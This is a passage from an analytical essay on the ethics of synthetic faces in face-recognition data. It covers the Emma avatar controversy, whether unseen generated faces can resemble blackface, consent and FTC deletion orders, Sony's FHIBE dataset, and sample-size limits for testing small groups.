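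Disabled people have faced similar exploitation. In 2025 the news site 404 Media found Instagram accounts that used AI to give women the facial features of people with Down syndrome, sometimes in videos taken from other creators, and used the results to sell sexual images. The operators took away those women's control over images of their own bodies and turned the features of people with Down syndrome into a sexual novelty.

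Ramesh (2026), in *AI-generated ads raise fresh concerns over racist online content*, reports that the game publisher Finji accused TikTok of running AI-altered versions of its advertisements, with racist and sexist imagery, without the company's approval. TikTok disputed parts of this account.

### The dispute over Emma

Three former Apple researchers founded Nuance Labs, a Seattle company, according to Schlosser (2026) in *Seattle’s Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression*. On November 9, 2026, the company released a video avatar called Emma, which looks like a young Black woman and reacts with facial expressions while the user is still talking. Within a week, Hill (2026) reported a backlash in *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface*.

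Emma's face and voice come from Courtney Goffney, a Black actress and dancer who got the job through an audition and licensed her likeness. In *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* (Skinner, 2026), Goffney said she was happy to be the person Emma was based on and would consider similar work, but wanted people to understand that she and the avatar were separate. Her case differs from Shudu's, where no Black woman had the original job, and even more from Renty and Delia's.

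Critics object to what the avatar represents. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway*, connects it with the Mammy, a stereotype of a Black woman who exists to comfort white people. Users can say whatever they like to Emma, and it will keep listening. The article quotes the writer Rebecca Carroll, who called the wish for a simulated exchange with a Black woman "weird and gross". Jalloh (2026), in *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, accepts that Goffney agreed and was paid, but asks who was present when the company decided that this face should be Black. Jalloh argues that because outsiders cannot inspect a company's hiring, they will treat its silence as an answer.

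Nuance Labs says it considered more than 200 performers and that the actress worked with its team and chose the name Emma. In its launch announcement, *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), the company also explains why it used a real person. It argues that averaging many people gives a muted face, whereas "optimize for a label and you get a cartoon". Emma's expressions are supposed to be one woman's own mannerisms, and Emma never claims to be human. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of caricature, but the company published it before the criticism began, and it does not address who made the decision. Newsweek later asked the company for comment and printed no response.

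Courquet-Lesaulnier reports that Goffney also asked for limits on what Emma would say about politics, race and religion. Goffney explained that Emma, though "clearly Black", would not discuss being Black with users. The limits seem to protect Goffney from having opinions attributed to her that she does not hold. They also seem to give users a Black woman's appearance without anything she might say about being Black, which is close to what some critics dislike about the avatar. It is not obvious that a company could let Emma talk about being Black without attributing such opinions to Goffney.

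The term "digital blackface" fits Emma less well than it fits the food-benefit videos. Goffney, a Black woman, performed the part and approves of the result, and the avatar can object when users are rude. The Mammy role is one that users may give Emma, more than one that Goffney or the company scripted. Still, Goffney consented only to the use of her own likeness, and her consent doesn't determine how other Black women feel about millions of people practicing conversation on a face like theirs.

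### Which harms needed an audience

Ridicule depends on an audience more than the other wrongs do. Rice needed people to laugh at Jim Crow, and the invented women on TikTok did harm because millions saw them and some believed them. Staged authenticity also depends on viewers, since Curtis's photograph with the clock removed could mislead only people who saw it.

Forced exposure wrongs people even if the public never sees the images. Zealy had wronged Renty and Delia before anyone outside the studio saw their pictures. The decades the pictures spent in a cabinet did not undo that wrong, and Harvard's later use of Renty's portrait may have added to it. The transgender YouTubers lost control of their videos when researchers copied them, no matter how few people opened the folder.

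Ranking people requires only someone prepared to act on the result, such as a prison official or a border guard with a face classifier. Displacement requires a buyer, such as a studio that uses a generated performer and saves a real performer's fee, even if the film is never released. A developer who generates faces for training also avoids paying people to sit for photographs. This is true whether or not the wrongs that depend on viewers can also arise with pictures that only a machine processes.

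## Whether an image seen only by a machine can wrong anyone

Wang and colleagues raise this question in a short passage on correcting for small groups. They see no clear moral problem with SMOTE's interpolated records, but manipulated pictures of faces can "feel viscerally wrong" to them, and some generated faces remind them of blackface. They leave open whether generating faces is justified if it helps a model and spares a small group from researchers who would otherwise seek out more of its photographs. They also leave open whether a developer may make these pictures for a model alone, if the problem is how they look to people who know the history.

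### The pictures behind the question

Their example of a manipulation that feels wrong is the opening picture of *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation* (Yucer, Akçay and colleagues, 2020). It shows how the researchers used CycleGAN to give an African face Asian features and then change it back. They hoped that a recognition model trained on several racial versions of the same person would learn to ignore race when identifying people.

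One experiment used photographs of 300 people from each of four groups (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian) and added three edited versions of every photograph, one for each of the other groups. Accuracy on African faces rose by about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the training method. Another experiment used photographs of more than 8,000 people, most of them white, and edited only the faces of people who were not white. The model then made about 594 mistakes on 6,000 pairs of African faces, instead of 633. But its mistakes on white faces rose from about 317 to 377, its mistakes on Indian faces also rose, and average accuracy fell slightly.

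Neither this larger experiment nor the opening picture includes a white person edited to look Black, so the comparison to a white performer in makeup is looser than the word "blackface" suggests. The smaller experiment, however, did include edits from white to African.

### An argument against unseen faces

The worry can be stated as an argument with three premises:

1. Changing or inventing a group's faces for other people's benefit has the features that made blackface wrong.
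2. Those features do not depend on an audience.
3. They outweigh any gain in accuracy, or they mean that the gain should not count at all.

If all three are true, a developer should not generate such faces even when only a model will process them.

### How much a generated face resembles blackface

The best support for the comparison comes from Zheng and Stear's *Imagining in Oppressive Contexts, or, What's Wrong with Blackface?* (2023), which begins with two songs. Fans of Portsmouth's football team sing that Southampton fans must surrender or die, which seems harmless. Members of an American fraternity sang about lynching Black people, which caused outrage. Neither group had to mean what it sang. Zheng and Stear attribute the difference to the surrounding society. Nobody loses a job or a home for supporting Southampton, whereas the fraternity's song drew on attitudes that help keep Black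 people at a disadvantage in many parts of life. They borrow the term "controlling image" from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins for a portrayal that makes such injustice look natural.

On this account, blackface can be wrong without mockery or bad intentions. A professor at the University of Oregon blackened her face for a Halloween party to celebrate an anti-racist book. Zheng and Stear argue that the civil rights movement fixed the meaning of blackface so firmly that she could hardly avoid invoking anti-Black attitudes. A developer may have equally good intentions, and a program that changes the skin color, eyes and hair in a photograph does roughly the same thing as a performer's makeup.

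But the account also provides a strong objection. Zheng and Stear argue that blackface is oppressive because of the attitudes it invokes, such as the idea that Black people are lazy, ignorant or content with their own oppression. A plain portrait of a woman who does not exist suggests none of these things, and nobody is impersonating her. De Vries, in *Why Shouldn't Race Be a Costume?*, examines five objections to wearing makeup to look like a member of another race as part of a personal costume, and concludes that none of them had force in several well-known cases. If he is right, a portrait with no performer should be even easier to defend.

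Saying that the developer has taken features that belong to someone else does not explain the wrong either. A writer for the philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds finds digital blackface troubling but rejects the explanation that people are performing traits that "aren't theirs". That explanation seems to assume that there is a Black way of looking or speaking, which is close to the stereotype critics want to avoid. It is also not enough to say that the generated faces are used for other people's benefit, since a hospital that buys a model trained on synthetic patient records benefits too. The comparison with blackface is convincing for faces that reproduce a racist stereotype, but much less convincing for ordinary-looking ones.

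### Expression without an audience

A picture that nobody sees cannot offend or mislead a viewer, so any wrong must lie in making or using it. In *Expressive Theories of Law*, Anderson and Pildes give a reason to think such a wrong is possible. They were replying to the legal scholar Matthew Adler, who was skeptical of theories that judge actions by what they express. For Anderson and Pildes, an action expresses a state of mind if it shows that state in a form people could recognize. Communication also requires the intention that others recognize it. A shoplifter's furtive glances express an intention to steal, even though the shoplifter doesn't want anyone to recognize that intention.

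Suppose your neighbors casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn. Besides the litter, you suffer what Anderson and Pildes call an expressive harm, because the neighbors' action shows disregard for you. If the wind had blown the bottles there, you would have only the litter. A person can express disrespect without intending or realizing it, because the meaning of an action depends partly on a society's history and practices.

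The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman applied a similar idea to discrimination in 2008. A principal who seats students by race demeans the Black students, whereas one who seats them by last name does not, because of what racial separation has meant in the United States. In Hellman's view, seating by race demeans them whatever the principal intends, and even if no student feels demeaned.

Zheng and Stear give an example even closer to an unseen image. In the segregated South, a shopkeeper hangs a "Whites Only" sign so badly that nobody ever sees it. They say that hanging the sign is oppressive even if it has no effects. They take the same view of some private fantasies.

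However, the sign states a policy that the shopkeeper endorses, and a training picture usually states nothing. Some of the mechanisms that Zheng and Stear describe also seem to require other people. A sexist joke at work can license further sexism by making it acceptable for colleagues to respond with another joke, but a training run involves no colleagues who could respond. An image can also normalize a stereotype a little more each time someone sees it, but a picture that nobody views seems to have no such effect. Their remaining claim is that a stereotyped image can form part of an oppressive system through its content alone. This could be true of an unseen caricature, although an image seen only by a machine lacks even the one person who entertains a private fantasy.

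Anderson and Pildes also judge an action by the reasons for it. In their example, you stay away from your mother in the hospital either to avoid infecting her or to spare yourself some unpleasantness. The behavior is the same, but the second reason makes it callous. Two developers could likewise generate identical faces of older Black women. One knows that her model often fails these women and does not want to copy their photographs from the web without asking. The other wants to avoid paying people to sit for photographs and has never checked whether the model works for older Black women. The second developer shows disregard for these women, but would show just as much if the synthetic data were rows of numbers instead of faces.

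This is a problem for the argument, which needs one feature that both explains what was wrong with blackface and can be present without viewers. Ridicule explains much of what was wrong with blackface, but it mostly depends on people laughing. Disregard needs no viewers, but it is present in many decisions that nobody would compare with blackface, such as never testing a model on a small group. Caricature is the best candidate. If Zheng and Stear are right, a generated face that reproduces a racist stereotype is objectionable even if no one opens the file, so the argument applies to some unseen faces but not all.

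### Whether accuracy can make up for it

Suppose that generating a set of faces does express contempt. Anderson and Pildes hold that we cannot add expressive harms to other harms and choose the option with the smallest total. In their view, respect for people determines which principles we may act on, and consequences matter when we apply those principles. A law that segregated buses would not become acceptable because it shortened everyone's journey. Likewise, 39 fewer mistakes in 6,000 would be the wrong kind of reason to treat a group with contempt.

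Zheng and Stear make a weaker claim. The flaw they identify always counts against an image, but artistic, educational or other ethical considerations can outweigh it. Anderson and Pildes also take consequences into account, since caring about people largely means caring about what happens to them. Science News reports that face recognition once had error rates up to 100 times as high for some groups as for white men. A developer who could reduce such a gap but refuses because of what the remedy might express could also be showing disregard, so putting respect first does not settle the matter.

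The size of the gain also matters if objections can be weighed against benefits. Yucer and colleagues obtained a small improvement for African faces, but in their larger experiment the model made more mistakes overall. Even a modest objection could be enough to reject their method. Rejecting Jain and colleagues' synthetic faces would require a more serious objection, because they made recognition more accurate for every group.

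### People usually do see the pictures

Images that no person ever sees may be rare. Yucer and colleagues printed some of their successful and failed edits, and Wang and colleagues were reacting to a published picture. VentureBeat describes a project that tested for bias with generated faces, where human annotators tried to remove those with visible flaws. Developers also release whole datasets, such as the faces Microsoft rendered, and can then no longer control who looks at them or why.

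Even if a developer keeps all the pictures private, someone should look at them. Software can find duplicates and missing eyes, and an image model may recognize some caricatures, but that model could share the generator's stereotypes. People can check a sample with fairly little effort. If 1% of the faces were caricatures, a random sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. If nobody looks, the pictures have no human audience, but the developer will not know whether they contain anything that could be objectionable even unseen.

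Zheng and Stear make an exception for uses that reject a stereotype, as when a film history class studies *The Birth of a Nation*. A reviewer who looks for offensive caricatures among generated faces in order to delete them is closer to that class than to the audience at a minstrel show. This supports careful review and limited publication more than a ban.

### Changing race and nothing else

Another objection applies even if no person sees the image. A race-editing program seems to show how someone would look if their race were different and everything else stayed the same. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, doubts that such a comparison makes sense. In 2019 she criticized the common idea that discrimination is whatever would change if one could switch only a person's race. She argues that race consists largely of how a society treats and regards people, so changing it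 would also change much of what the comparison is meant to hold fixed.

In 2020 Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a similar argument about sex. Researchers often draw diagrams in which sex causes other features, such as the department a student applies to. But some of these features may be part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, rather than effects of it. In that case researchers cannot vary sex while holding those features fixed. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argued in 2021 that developers who use such comparisons need to be clear about what a social category is and what they are holding fixed.

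In *Machine Learning, Synthetic Data, and the Politics of Difference*, Jacobsen (2025) describes Datagen, an Israeli company that closed in 2024. Datagen let customers build synthetic people from a catalog that listed ethnicities such as "north_european" and "southeast_asian" along with eyebrows, glasses and beards. Jacobsen objects that these options reflected stereotypes and treated race as separate from wider questions of power. Elam, in *Digital Griots, Wampum Codes, and Choreo-Robotics*, also warns of the ethical harms of uncritically treating race as a data point.

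Race proved hard to isolate even in the pictures that Yucer and colleagues made, since a classifier assigned only 49% of them to the intended race. When the researchers trained CycleGAN longer and on more pairs, this figure rose but face recognition got worse, because the program also altered features that made each person recognizable. This suggests that the more convincingly the method changes a face's race, the less the picture helps a model recognize the person, though it does not prove a philosophical claim about what race is.

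Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a bundle of elements, some of which researchers can change separately, such as the name on a job application. A developer could therefore defend editing faces by claiming only that the program changes skin color, hair and eye shape, not that it shows who the person would have been. This defense works if the aim is only to make a model less sensitive to those features, but it works less well if the developer then counts the edited picture as a member of the group. A critic named O'Sullivan told VentureBeat that race is more than skin color, and that a generator trained mainly on white people will fail to represent other features more common on Black faces.

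The objection applies most directly to edited photographs, but also to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paired male and female faces and to a table in which someone changes only the race column. Rendered people raise a related problem when one person's skin covers a face shape more common in another group. A text prompt is a borderline case, especially if the developer changes only the word for race. The objection hardly applies to SMOTE within a single cell, where both original people belong to the group, or to a diffusion model that generates a whole new face from what it has learned about a group, and it does not apply to reweighting at all.

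### Five changes to the case

A developer could store only the numbers from which StyleGAN2 would make a face, which is a little like keeping undeveloped film. Maheshwari and colleagues' method never makes a face at all. It is hard to see how a list of numbers could express contempt, because nobody could recognize contempt in it. But the boundary between numbers and pictures depends on technology, and Karpukhin and colleagues already use a diffusion model to turn similar lists into pictures. If the objection were that outsiders should not invent members of a group, the format would make no difference, and SMOTE would be as objectionable as a generated face.

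If the developer deletes the pictures before anyone sees them, nobody can laugh at them or mistake them for real people. A deleted caricature might still be objectionable for the same reason as the hidden "Whites Only" sign. Deletion also does nothing for someone whose photograph the developer edited without asking, or for people who might have earned money by sitting for photographs. And if the finished model fails older Black women, an auditor cannot examine the deleted training faces to learn whether they were caricatures or simply looked too much alike.

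Any problem with the content of generated faces would remain if members of the group made them, because a Black developer using the same program, prompt and random seed as a white one would get the same faces. Zheng and Stear note that Black minstrel performers also had to blacken their faces, and their definition of blackface covers performers of any complexion. They do think that artists can turn a stereotype against itself, as Spike Lee did in *Bamboozled*, a film about a modern minstrel show, but a training set contains no such criticism. The developer's race matters more if the complaint is that outsiders control a group's image and profit from it, and it matters most when the group will own and use the model. Even then, a few developers cannot speak for everyone in the group.

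Generated white faces attract little objection, which is consistent with Zheng and Stear's account. Southampton fans can be the target of a violent song without being oppressed, and a portrait of an invented white man likewise supports no system that oppresses white people. However, a rule that allowed only white synthetic faces would perversely let developers stop copying white people's photographs from the web while forcing them to keep collecting everyone else's. Some generated white faces are also more open to objection. In their smaller experiment, Yucer and colleagues turned African faces white, and lightening a Black person's face recalls a long preference for lighter skin in advertising and film.

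Finally, the developer could invent a whole new person, which avoids altering a real person's face and largely avoids the problem of switching race. But Document Journal (2023), in an article about Levi's AI-generated models, objects to using "images of non-existent people to serve as a token of a type". One of its examples is the woman on a 1993 *Time* cover, whom the magazine created by blending faces from several ethnic groups and presented as the new face of America. An advertiser may want one face to represent a whole group, but training a recognition model requires synthetic people who look different from one another. Developers therefore have a technical reason to avoid what Document Journal criticizes, although a generator trained on few members of a group may still produce faces of a single type.

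### Whether the feeling of wrongness is evidence

Wang and colleagues rely on how the pictures feel, and that feeling deserves some weight. According to Anderson and Pildes, emotions make things stand out when we deliberate. A parent alarmed by a toddler poking a key into an electrical outlet sees the danger as an urgent reason to act. Someone who knows the history of blackface may similarly notice a resemblance in the pictures before being able to explain it.

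But people have this feeling when they see a picture, so it is weak evidence about pictures that nobody sees. Someone who recoils from imagining an unseen face has, in effect, looked at it. The feeling may also come from the blurred features or strange lighting that edited faces often have, which can be disturbing whatever the person's race. Zheng and Stear similarly suggest that people who feel no use of blackface could ever be acceptable may be reacting to other wrongs, such as knowingly causing offense.

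Researchers could test this by showing people faces edited to change race, age or lighting, with equally visible flaws, and asking which ones seem wrong. If the racial edits stood out, particularly to members of the groups shown, the feeling would be better evidence about pictures that people see. To learn about unseen pictures, the researchers would have to describe the procedure without showing any faces and ask whether people still object.

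The absence of discomfort is weak evidence too. Large audiences enjoyed minstrel shows, and in 1841 the Black journalist Samuel Cornish lamented how many African Americans were among them.

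## Consent, claims of diversity and the choice to photograph real people

Even people who are comfortable with generated faces can object to how they are made or what their developers claim for them. Face generators learn from photographs of real people, most of whom never agreed to this, and a company can cite the generated faces as evidence that it has dealt with bias. Cedric Whitney and Justin Norman raise both objections in *Real Risks of Fake Data*. They noticed the problems during a project that used synthetic faces, though they still think the project was justified.

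### Testing face recognition on altered and invented faces

Companies that sell face recognition often advertise accuracy of 97% or more, but they usually measure it under ideal conditions. The police may use the same software on a blurred frame from a security camera, and officers and judges are not well placed to check the advertised figure. One of the two researchers therefore built a more realistic test. The researcher took a photograph from CASIA-WebFace, the set of celebrity pictures, and made a digital lineup of that person and others with mathematically similar faces. The researcher then gradually degraded the photograph and measured how often a model still picked the right person.

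Degrading a picture may affect some groups more than others. Whitney and Norman give the example of converting pictures to black and white, which could divide faces more sharply by apparent race. They kept the mix of skin tones close to that of accepted real datasets, but they warn that developers rarely know which alterations affect which groups.

The celebrity photographs also lacked some kinds of people, so the project needed rendered faces. It used software from Synthesis AI, which lets customers choose age, race, gender, hair, pose and lighting. In an early trial, the researchers set the software to vary race at random. Most of the faces it returned were white, although the set was evenly split by gender and looked diverse at first glance. The software also lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

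A random choice from a menu can return only the options listed, and checking race and gender separately may not show that Black women are missing.

Whitney and Norman distinguish statistical diversity from representational diversity. A dataset has statistical diversity if it has enough faces in each category. It has representational diversity if those faces also cover the ways members of each group look, which depend partly on culture, including hairstyles and clothing. Their example of a dataset with statistical but not representational diversity is Microsoft's 100,000 rendered faces, built from 511 scans. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men and fewer were of Black women, and Microsoft published little about how it chose their hair and clothing.

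The distinction is useful, but it applies to real photographs as well as synthetic faces. A thousand photographs of Black actresses, for example, would be a poor guide to how Black women over 65 look. A developer cannot measure representational diversity from the synthetic faces alone. Software can calculate how much the faces differ from one another, but the developer needs photographs of real members of the group to check whether the faces differ in the same ways those members do.

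### Diversity-washing

Whitney and Norman warn that synthetic data can lead to diversity-washing, a superficial fix for poor representation. Suppose critics point out that a company's test set has hardly any older Black women. The company renders 5,000 images of such women from a dozen scans and announces that they now make up a tenth of the set. A police department might then buy the software, believing it has been tested on this group. The company would have made the product look more legitimate without learning much about its errors.

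Helm, Lipp and Pujadas (2024) make a broader version of the complaint in *Generating reality and silencing debate*. They argue that vendors' advertising of synthetic data as "unbiased" discourages people from asking who designs AI systems and whom those systems serve. On their account, the problem moves from collecting data to designing it, and the same companies still make the decisions.

The charge of diversity-washing depends on the remedy being superficial. When Jain and colleagues added synthetic faces to real photographs, recognition of real people improved in every group, so their remedy was not superficial in terms of accuracy. A company can largely answer the charge by publishing its error rates on real photographs of the group and the number of people photographed. That would not satisfy critics who object to building the system at all.

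Synthetic tests can also expose false claims. Whitney and Norman defend their project by saying it was meant to keep unfounded claims about face recognition out of criminal cases. If a model cannot recognize rendered faces in poor light, there is reason to question its seller's claims, but success on the same faces is much weaker evidence that the model recognizes real people.

Birhane, in *Cheap science, real harm*, denies that synthetic data can add diversity. The paper mainly criticizes using language models in place of human participants, as in a United Nations University proposal to simulate refugees in Chad and eastern Sudan. Birhane cites an audit of nearly 4,000 public datasets that found little representation of Africa or South America. Another study found that language models describe African, Asian and Hispanic Americans as more alike than white Americans. Data from such a model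 is "a model of a model", so in Birhane's view it repeats the stereotypes in the original data and erases marginalized people a second time. Birhane also draws on Black feminist scholars, who hold that people at the margins know things from experience that others easily miss, just as someone who fits a chair perfectly may not realize that it hurts other people's backs.

Birhane's argument is persuasive about testimony, since a simulated refugee cannot report a camp problem that nobody has written about. It applies only partly to faces, because a training picture does not have to convey anyone's experience. The worry about sameness does apply to faces. When Karpukhin and colleagues asked a text-to-image model for equal numbers from each group, the faces became more alike. But some generated faces have helped models recognize real people, so the argument is a stronger objection to calling such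 faces diverse than to ever training on them.

### Consent and orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so much of the enforcement falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company deceives people if, for example, it breaks a promise in its privacy policy, and the FTC does not have to prove intent. In 2019 the agency ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to delete personal data it had obtained from Facebook users. According to the law journal Jotwell, the order also covered "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part" from that data. Two years later the FTC made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete face-recognition models trained on its users' pictures.

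Model deletion is a stronger deterrent than a small fine, because a company can lose the product it built. But the regulator has to show that the company collected the data deceptively, work out which models came from it, and check that the company deleted them. Whitney and Norman argue that synthetic data makes all of this harder. A company that trains a recognition model on 500,000 generated faces bought from another firm holds no photographs of real people, so it has broken no promise about them. The seller may not have recorded which photographs trained its generator. The people in those photographs probably won't find out that their faces contributed, so they are unlikely to complain.

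The FTC could still act if the finished system harmed people. In 2023 it brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely criminals. Whitney and Norman note that the company had also used store footage without customers' consent, so a regulator could have stepped in before anyone was falsely accused. If the training faces had been synthetic, the FTC would have had to rely on a claim of unfairness, which requires substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

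This is a serious practical problem, but synthetic data is still subject to the law. Read literally, the Cambridge Analytica wording would cover a generator trained on the forbidden data, the faces it produced and any model trained on those faces, since all of them originated in part from that data. However, the regulator would lack proof. Requiring developers to record which photographs trained each generator, and which generator made each dataset, would supply much of that proof.

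The FTC has since become less willing to order deletion. It used the remedy often under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency from 2021 to 2025. CyberScoop reported in 2023 that these orders had become more frequent, and one that year covered models an education company had built with schoolchildren's data. Some lawyers thought the remedy had spread too far. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, by the legal scholar Christina Lee, notes that regulators and litigants had begun to seek deletion even when the harm came from a model's use rather than its creation, and concludes that the remedy is often inappropriate. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people viewed deletion as among "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) adds that recent settlements with Disney and the dating site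 OkCupid required no deletion.

The FTC alleged that OkCupid had shared users' photographs and locations with an unrelated company, contrary to its privacy promises. The company, Clarifai, develops face recognition and received nearly three million photographs in 2014. Clarifai told the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photographs, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

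So the users got roughly the outcome of a deletion order, but 12 years late and without an order. The Next Web notes that nobody knows whether other models derived from the deleted ones survive. If Clarifai had used the pictures to train a face generator and sold its output, the buyers could have kept using the faces, perhaps without knowing where they came from. At present, the agency's reluctance to order deletion may matter more than Whitney and Norman's fear that synthetic data would weaken this powerful remedy.

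### A generator trained only on willing people

Suppose a company pays 1,000 people to sit for photographs, tells them the photographs will train a face generator, and uses no other pictures. The company has deceived nobody, and Whitney and Norman accept that synthetic data can be a reasonable choice when it comes from people who properly consented. Most of their objection to how developers obtain faces would not apply here.

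Some of the problem would remain, because a woman who agreed to help generate faces may not want them used to train a system for the police, and she may be unable to find out whether they are. The company could reduce this problem by licensing the faces for particular uses and keeping a list of buyers.

Withdrawal is harder to handle. If each of the 1,000 people has a 1% chance of withdrawing in a given year, about ten will, and at least one almost certainly will. To honor each request fully, the company would have to retrain the generator and replace every face it had made, and its customers would have to retrain their own models. A yearly update might be practical, but some people's faces would stay in use for months after they withdrew.

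Consent from the 1,000 also does not cover everyone else whom the faces represent. If 12 of them are Black women over 65, those 12 largely determine what the generator treats as typical of older Black women. On privacy, Helm and colleagues similarly argue that synthetic data may separate a person from her own record but not from her group. A recognition model trained on the faces may later make decisions about women who never heard of the project.

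Requiring the company to get consent from every older Black woman would be too strict. Researchers run trials with volunteers without asking every patient who has the disease, and under such a requirement a single refusal would block a system that many members of the group wanted. Whitney and Norman suggest a more workable approach, letting communities create or govern synthetic data about themselves. Their model is Indigenous data sovereignty, a movement in which Indigenous peoples claim authority over data about their members and reject categories imposed by outsiders. This approach would give a group some say in how its generated faces look and who may use them, though members would still have to decide who speaks for the group.

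### Sparing a small group from repeated requests

Synthetic data can also protect people. Developers who want more pictures of a small group must find its members, persuade them to take part and store images that could later leak. If ten developers each want 500 people from a community of 2,000 adults, the average member would have to take part two or three times, whereas in a population of two million hardly anyone would be asked twice. A generator could let developers share the few pictures that already exist, without contacting most members.

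The protection matters most for people who have reasons not to be found. Suitable synthetic faces, had they existed, could have spared the transgender YouTubers whose videos researchers copied. Whitney and Norman acknowledge that making disadvantaged people more visible in data often hurts them, even when the aim is to serve them better, because others then use the data to make decisions about them.

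But the defense can easily become an excuse, because synthetic data saves developers the most money on groups that are expensive to reach, such as people who are poor, live in remote places or distrust researchers. Developers who never meet a group's members also never hear that the product does not suit them, or that they would rather not have it. Baggio argues, in the case of medical AI, that synthetic data can amplify existing biases and complicate informed consent, and that researchers should remove the barriers that keep underserved people out of studies. Whether developers are sparing a group or ignoring it depends largely on whether anyone asked its members which they would prefer.

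### Faces for a gift card, faces from Flickr

Attempts to make face data fairer by photographing real people have sometimes gone badly wrong. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that Google had hired the staffing company Randstad to collect face scans for unlocking its Pixel 4 phone. Former workers said their managers had told them to look for people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and to offer them $5 gift cards. Some said they were told to present the scan as a game or to hide that they were recording. Google suspended the work and said it had wanted the phone to recognize people with many skin tones.

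The goal was reasonable, since a phone that fails to recognize Black owners serves them worse. But by the workers' accounts, the people photographed did not give informed consent, and people who badly need $5 are in a weak position to refuse. The project put the burden of correcting the imbalance on some of the people least able to protect themselves, who were also unlikely to buy the phone.

Earlier that year IBM had released Diversity in Faces, a collection of nearly a million photographs from the website Flickr with descriptions of the people's appearance. Price (2019) reports in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* that IBM promoted it as a way to reduce bias but had not obtained express consent from the photographers or the people shown. The pictures had Creative Commons licenses, which permit reuse. But the photographer grants such a license,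 and it does not show that the people in the pictures, such as guests at a wedding, agreed to the reuse.

Illinois residents sued IBM under a state law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data. The court's 2020 ruling only allowed the main claims to proceed, although Whitney and Norman write that the court affirmed a violation.

### Sony's attempt to do it properly

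Sony AI tried to show that developers can collect diverse pictures with consent. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting dataset, FHIBE, in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. FHIBE contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a picture.

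Sony required its contractors to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times that minimum. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony then has 30 days to act on the request. It removes the pictures, releases a new version and tells everyone who downloaded the old one to delete it. But participants also had to accept that withdrawal cannot affect software or publications that others have already derived from their data. Using real photographs instead of synthetic faces therefore does not prevent people from losing some control over how their data is used, even when they take part on unusually good terms.

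FHIBE's terms of use protect participants but also limit how useful the dataset is. Users may not train models on it, except for tools that detect or reduce bias, so it cannot replace generated training faces. They also may not use it to evaluate systems for law enforcement. This may reassure participants, but it prevents auditors from using FHIBE to check the software behind wrongful arrests. Sony excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, probably because of those states' privacy laws, so some of the people with the strongest legal rights over their faces could not take part.

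Contractors offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave dishonest participants a reason to submit someone else's picture. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. They then searched online for a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, found pictures of 14, and removed those 14 as well. At the same rate, searching for the other 1,617 would turn up more than 50. A picture online does not prove that its subject never consented, but even with these checks, Xiang and colleagues could not be sure that everyone pictured had agreed to take part.

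The cost was also high. Sony collected 28,703 pictures for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and spent about $450,000 more on checks, legal work and a data platform, not counting the time of 25 staff. Only 36% of the pictures reached the final dataset, so each usable picture cost about $30 to collect. At that price, collecting 500,000 pictures, the number Karpukhin and colleagues generated for training, would have cost about $15 million.

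Using FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues still found differences that developers could act on. Models tended to perform worst on older people and on people with darker skin or African ancestry, and the largest gaps were between intersectional groups. Three face-verification models were less accurate for people who use "she" pronouns, which the researchers traced to greater variation in hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the model less sensitive to hair, without photographing more women. A good test on a limited number of volunteers may reduce the need for both synthetic faces and more photographs of real people.

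Its coverage is much thinner for small groups, even though Xiang and colleagues' contractors recruited around the world. When the researchers divided people by age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine pictures each. Participants could submit up to ten pictures and gave about six on average, so a typical group probably has one or two people. To find the groups on which models performed best and worst, the researchers included only groups with at least ten people, which would exclude roughly half or more of the 1,234.

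### How much each member would have to give

Developers could ask each member of a small group for more pictures, but this soon stops helping. Pictures of the same person are not independent, because a model that fails on someone once is likely to fail on that person again. If *n* people give *m* pictures each, a standard approximation is

effective number of pictures = *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar a model's results are for different pictures of one person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With 40 people, ten pictures each and a ρ of 0.3, the 400 pictures give about as much information as 108 independent ones. If the model succeeds on 80% of them, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points. Asking everyone for 50 pictures instead of ten would give the equivalent of only 127 independent pictures and reduce the margin to about 7 points, and no number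 of pictures per person could raise that equivalent above 133.

The limit is stricter for false matches between members of the group. Forty people form 780 pairs, but eight form only 28. If a model confuses one pair in 1,000, a test on 40 people has about a 46% chance of finding no errors, and a test on eight has about a 97% chance. More pictures of the same people add no new pairs, so the developer needs more people.

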